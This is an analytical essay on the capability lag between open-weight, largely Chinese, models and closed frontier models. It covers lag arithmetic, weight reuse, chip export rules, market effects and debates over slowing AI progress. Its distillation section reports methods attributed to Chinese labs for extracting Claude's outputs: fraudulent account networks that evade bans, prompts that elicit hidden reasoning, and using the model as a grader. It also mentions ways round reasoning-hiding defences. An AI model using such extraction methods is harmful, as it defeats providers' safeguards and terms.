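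Raschka's figures for the day of release are naturally lower than an average over time. Suppose that each new open-weight leader starts 64 days behind and stays the best for 120 days. Its lag grows from 64 days to 184, and the average is

(64 + 184) / 2 = 124 days

or about four months. A lag of two months at release and an average of four can therefore describe the same series of models.

None of these estimates covers closed models that a developer has finished but not yet released or shared with testers. Cloutier and colleagues write that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, the company took another 114 days to release Fable. Open-weight developers also need time between training and release, so accounting for these delays should add only the difference between the two to the lag.

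Poor hosting can make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers often run these models through outside companies that promise not to store data, so that private problems stay secret, but faults in those companies' software can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. It also used the instructions Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without them. CAISI still found lags of six and eight months, so hosting is unlikely to explain most of the difference between public and private tests.

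The lag is longer for people without a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by up to a year. For a developer who cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro, that figure is more useful than Raschka's 64 days.

### A steady lag with a growing score gap

If the frontier advances at a constant speed,

score gap ≈ lag × points gained per year

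Since September 2024, the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year, while models without a reasoning stage have gained 6. A developer that stays six months behind would trail by 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one, even though its lag in months would be the same.

The frontier moves in jumps, so models with similar lags can have very different score gaps. By the ECI's best estimates, DeepSeek-V3 was 105 days behind when it came out in December 2024, and Alibaba's updated Qwen3-235B was 100 days behind in July 2025. V3 trailed by almost 10 points because the full o1 had just raised the frontier. Qwen trailed Grok 4, one of the best closed models at the time, by less than 2 points. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 two weeks later widened Qwen's gap to 4 points.

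In cybersecurity, for example, Mythos Preview recently put the frontier about seven months ahead of its trend. The next day, every open-weight model's lag was only one day longer, but its score gap had grown by about seven months of normal progress. The lag AISI measured had shrunk since 2025, but on ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent and Mythos Preview at 57 percent. A company defending its network needs to know how soon such a model will be free to download and how much more damage it could do than current free models.

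### Two forecasts from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that open models would have a much harder time competing. He argued that leading laboratories used to publish their methods but were now keeping the most important ones secret.

When Aschenbrenner made his forecast, DeepSeek-V2, one of the best open-weight models, scored slightly below the original GPT-4, which was almost 15 months old. GPT-4o, the best closed model, was about 4 points ahead of V2. In the first five months of 2026, the average lag had fallen to six months by the strict comparison, but the average score gap had grown to 8 points. Aschenbrenner was wrong about how quickly open-weight models could catch up, but right that the leaders' advantage in capability at any given moment would grow.

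In November 2024 Epoch AI's researchers put the lag at about a year and expected it to shorten in 2025, because Meta was scaling up its Llama models quickly. They later estimated 3.5 months, but part of the drop comes from a change of method, since the 2024 report had compared individual benchmarks and training computation. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B was about four and a half months behind when the forecast appeared. The lag fell to about a month with R1 in January 2025. By November 2025 it was back above six months, because the best open-weight models only matched o3, released that April.

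The forecast was therefore right about early 2025 but wrong about the end of the year. It also relied on Meta, but the models that narrowed the gap that year came from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

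## Whether the releases caused the closeness of rivals

Since 2023 developers have kept publishing good open-weight models, and no company has pulled far ahead of its rivals. That does not make the releases the cause. They can explain the closeness only if at least one of these is true:

- Developers near the front trained further from somebody else's weights.
- They learned something from a published model that they could not have learned as quickly in another way.
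- Free models took so much income from the leaders that they could not spend enough to get away.

### What developers near the front reused

The three leading companies were about 3 points apart on Epoch AI's index in late May 2026. The table lists recent models from the main developers, along with any known reuse.

| Developer | Model | ECI | Reused from published models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | Nothing known |
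| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Nothing known |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | Nothing known |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | Perhaps help from Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | DeepSeek-V3's architecture |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | No weights known |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | No weights known |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 146.5 | Most of Llama's architecture, for an early model |
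| Cursor | Composer 2 | not scored | Kimi K2.5's weights |

Closed developers disclose little about their training, so they may have reused more than anyone knows. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had a better model than any they could have downloaded, so starting from published weights would have set them back. Open weights therefore cannot explain why these three are so close.

Meta is a less clear case. If Bloomberg's report about the model code-named Avocado was right, and Avocado became Muse Spark, Meta used three competitors' open models in training it. Those models may have saved time, but they cannot account for Muse Spark's score, which was 14 points higher than that of gpt-oss-120b and 9 points higher than that of the Qwen3 model of July 2025.

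The Chinese developers closest to the frontier pre-trained their own models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Each company paid for its own training run, although it could have downloaded a base model from one of the others.

Weights made a much bigger difference to companies without a large model of their own, such as Cursor and Rakuten. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Sequoia, which invests in start-ups, thinks most American AI start-ups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products. It also describes an intermediate case, Thinking Machines, which pre-trained Inkling itself but began the fine-tuning with text generated by Kimi K2.5.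 Kimi's licence allowed this, whereas the leading closed developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output.

Downloading a base model also saves a rival a shrinking share of the work that leaders do, because it replaces only pre-training. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computation in early 2024 and would take 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training would grow from 5 to 55 percent. A release that includes the publisher's post-training saves a rival more, but only the work needed to reach the publisher's level.

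Developers close behind the leaders could still have learned methods from published models. The clearest candidate is how to build reasoning models, which DeepSeek explained publicly with R1 in January 2025. But Mint's *Don't look now, but China's AI is catching up fast* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all announced their own reasoning models by early December 2024. OpenAI had released its first o1 models only in September. Andrew Carr, a former fellow at OpenAI, told Mint that DeepSeek's researchers had "figured it out within a few months". R1 therefore mainly helped developers further back.

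### Distillation from closed models

A rival can also catch up by distilling a closed model. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
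| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, coordinating several tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic says the companies bought access from resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that it closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

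The companies did more than copy Claude's finished answers. DeepSeek gave Claude a completed response and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produced worked solutions for training. DeepSeek also used Claude as the reward model for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

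Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders have only Anthropic's description of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the three firms and supports export controls on chips. In the same announcement, it argued that observers wrongly took rapid Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed. Its account has some support from its competitors OpenAI and Google, which published evidence of similar campaigns in the same month, as Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

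None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not distillation.

Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns. In June it wrote to two US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September it had reported nearly 200 million exchanges in total and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. American export controls do not cover such use, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune, so Anthropic could only close accounts, tighten its defences and ask the government for help.

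### How much lag distillation removes

The number of exchanges reveals little without their length. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the February figures come to:

| Company | Tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion |

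DeepSeek's total is less than the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1 into six smaller models. Moonshot's total is at most about half a percent of the text it used to pre-train Kimi K2. But tens of billions of tokens from a stronger model is a lot of post-training data, so these volumes could have had either a large or a small effect.

The most explicit estimate in months comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, as reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* It has three steps:

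1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with computation in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its distilled models.

This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. But the result depends heavily on the first step. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months, and a ninefold advantage gives

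log₂ 9 × 3.25 ≈ 10.3 months

Subtracting 6.5 months would leave a lead of less than four months, well below the measured average. Either distillation recovers less than that or the time per doubling is longer.

The third step is also weak. DeepSeek trained small models on R1's complete reasoning, and most of those models had little ability to reason at length beforehand. A company that distils from Claude starts with a strong model of its own and has to guess at Claude's reasoning. No one has published a direct test, which would require training a near-frontier model twice, once with a closed model's answers and once without.

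Some researchers think distillation matters much less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but calls distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Interconnects adds that a model becomes less valuable to distill from over time. In its example, Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at long tasks with tools in February, but within months developers would be able to distill the same skill from other models.

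In April the White House said in a memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity skills as an example. If he is right, Zhipu must have added something of its own, since imitation alone would not normally make a model better than the one it imitates.

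Distillation and open weights can also work together, as when a company trains on Claude's answers and publishes the resulting model, which others then train on. If Anthropic's account of Moonshot is correct, Thinking Machines may have picked up some of Claude's behavior through Kimi K2.5. The published weights would then have spread an advance to developers further back, but the company close behind the leader would have obtained it from a closed model.

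### Other ways to catch up

Published methods let a rival skip some failed experiments. Staff who change companies take knowledge with them, though less of it reaches China than the fame of a few returning researchers suggests. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Suppliers sell the same datasets and reinforcement-learning environments to several laboratories, and according to ChinaTalk, a buyer who waits a few months often pays much less. Laboratories can also make the same advance independently at about the same time, as happened with reasoning models in late 2024.

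Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that these routes are probably too weak to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a company that understood a new closed model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep advancing. Zhipu and MiniMax still use much more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not removed most of that computation.

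But this argument is about companies with too few chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all afford large training runs, so the same routes may be enough for them. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, and the others work out what it did and build it into their own models, none of which requires anyone to publish weights.

### Autumn 2026 as a partial test

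In the autumn of 2026, Chinese developers began to lose access to both rented American chips and the outputs of closed American models, but they could still download one another's weights. If those weights were the reason they had stayed near the frontier, the losses should not have mattered much.

OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to catch attempts to extract it. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its measures had cut the data that distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI said its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. ChinaTalk, which reports both figures, says they may overstate the effect, because researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Also, when a closed model works on software,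 the customer still sees each action it takes and can test the code.

The chip restriction came from a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires data centres outside the United States to have a licence if they supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get the licence.

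Reuters interviewed people familiar with two of the affected companies, in an article carried as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*:

- Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to a delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 instead, built on an existing model a quarter of that size.
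- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expected 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, and Kimi K4 might not come out until the middle of 2027. A source said the safeguards had slowed the company too, and that it had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models.

These accounts suggest that free weights could not replace chips or closed models' outputs for either company. But the sources are anonymous, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame the US government. The account of Moonshot's distillation also conflicts with the company's denial in July.

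A more serious flaw in the test is that Moonshot and Zhipu publish some of the best open weights themselves. If both slow down, neither can download a better model from the other, and everyone else who depends on their releases must wait too. The restrictions therefore reduce the future supply of open weights, as well as computing power and training data.

Comparing Chinese developers with one another might be more informative. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects measures against distillation to affect updates to existing models soon. He expects the chip rule to affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while others combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. DeepSeek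 and Zhipu have been working with Huawei on its chips.

| What happens in 2027 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Moonshot and Alibaba slow down much more than DeepSeek and Zhipu | Rented chips had kept them close |
| All four slow down, including on small updates | Closed models' outputs had mattered a great deal |
| None of them slows down | The measures leak, or the companies' own research is enough |
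| One company starts from another's weights and stays close | Releases can keep a near-leader near the front |

### Where the nine months came from

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* claims that Chinese models could fall behind by up to nine months. It starts from an estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, and adds the effect of the new restrictions. The article doesn't say who made the nine-month estimate or how. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla got a lag of about 4.4 months by fitting data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

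The index readings do not yet show such an increase. Raschka's count put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December. The first article cites a lag of six to seven months from Epoch AI, but this appears to be the October result for cybersecurity, which predates the chip rule.

The same article reports an 18-point gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Mozilla had found a gap of only three points in September. American companies released stronger models in between, but the two gaps are not comparable because Artificial Analysis also changed the index, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks before the chip rule took effect, so any effect of the rule can appear only in later models. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but gives no figure.

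### Free models and the leaders' income

Open weights might still have kept rivals close by leaving the leaders with less money. If investors believed this, financial markets might react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren looked for such a difference in how markets reacted to 47 major releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed.

He followed US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. In theory, long-term interest rates rise when people expect either great abundance or catastrophe, because both make saving less worthwhile. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open release. For all 47 releases combined, the change was close to zero.

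The releases came so close together that their periods overlapped. The 47 periods of 31 trading days add up to more than 1,400 days, about twice as many as the sample contained. Björkegren used a regression to divide each day's movement among the releases near it, and the opposite pattern remained. He found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, or between models near the frontier and models far from it.

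This is evidence that investors treated the two kinds of release differently, but it does not explain why. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. He also assumes that companies chose their release dates independently of other financial news. Share prices would reflect expected profits more directly. American technology companies linked to AI may have had lower returns around open releases, especially in 2023 and 2024, but he considered these results too noisy to support a conclusion.

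Prices are firmer evidence of competition. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models selling for 70 to 90 percent less than closed models of equal ability. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, at 30 percent of the price. Customers also used open models heavily. Fireworks AI, which hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, about twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

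Anthropic's revenue still grew very fast. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that it added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue after the general release of Claude Code, its programming agent, in May 2025. In that period, Chinese companies published the updated R1, Kimi K2 and several generations of GLM. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay critical of Anthropic, that the company also reported two profitable quarters in a row.

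Anthropic might have earned even more without free competitors, but the closest substitute for its models was another closed model, from OpenAI, and the two companies together released a new model every 51 days on average. In the earlier pricing example, a free model lowers the leader's price only if a closed rival hasn't already forced it that low. The leaders also had nine or sixteen times the computing power of the Chinese laboratories, so lost sales are unlikely to have left them short of money for training.

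### What a lead is for

The size of the lead became a question of safety policy in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments.

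Amodei thought that slowing down within democracies would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed by more than that. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2017. Estimates of the current lag range from about two to ten months, so the lead alone would not give developers the year or two that Amodei wants. It would have to grow, or China would have to slow down as well.

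Amodei treats the lead as a fixed amount of time that the United States can use up. ChinaTalk disputes this. Suppose that following American models closely saves Chinese laboratories six months. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese laboratories would learn from it six months later, and the true gap might hardly change. Parrack also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its real advantage is in chips, not a few months of research. However, ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on the disputed estimate of how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation. If Chinese progress is mostly independent, as *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* maintains, every month of American delay would shorten the lead by nearly a month.

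Qian raised a different objection in December. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better, so the time to slow down never comes. She also thinks many people confuse the lead in capability with other things, such as China's electricity supply or the popularity of its open-weight models, and so feel that China is catching up regardless of test results. In September, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, had asked which capabilities the United States needed to lead in, by how much and for how long. Donald Trump saw the lead as a reason not to slow down, because doing so might let China overtake the United States. Kumari (2026), in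 *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Chinese open-weight releases do not change the American lead over China. Amazon's Ergo did not directly shorten that lead either, because it ranked below the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro in Raschka's comparison.
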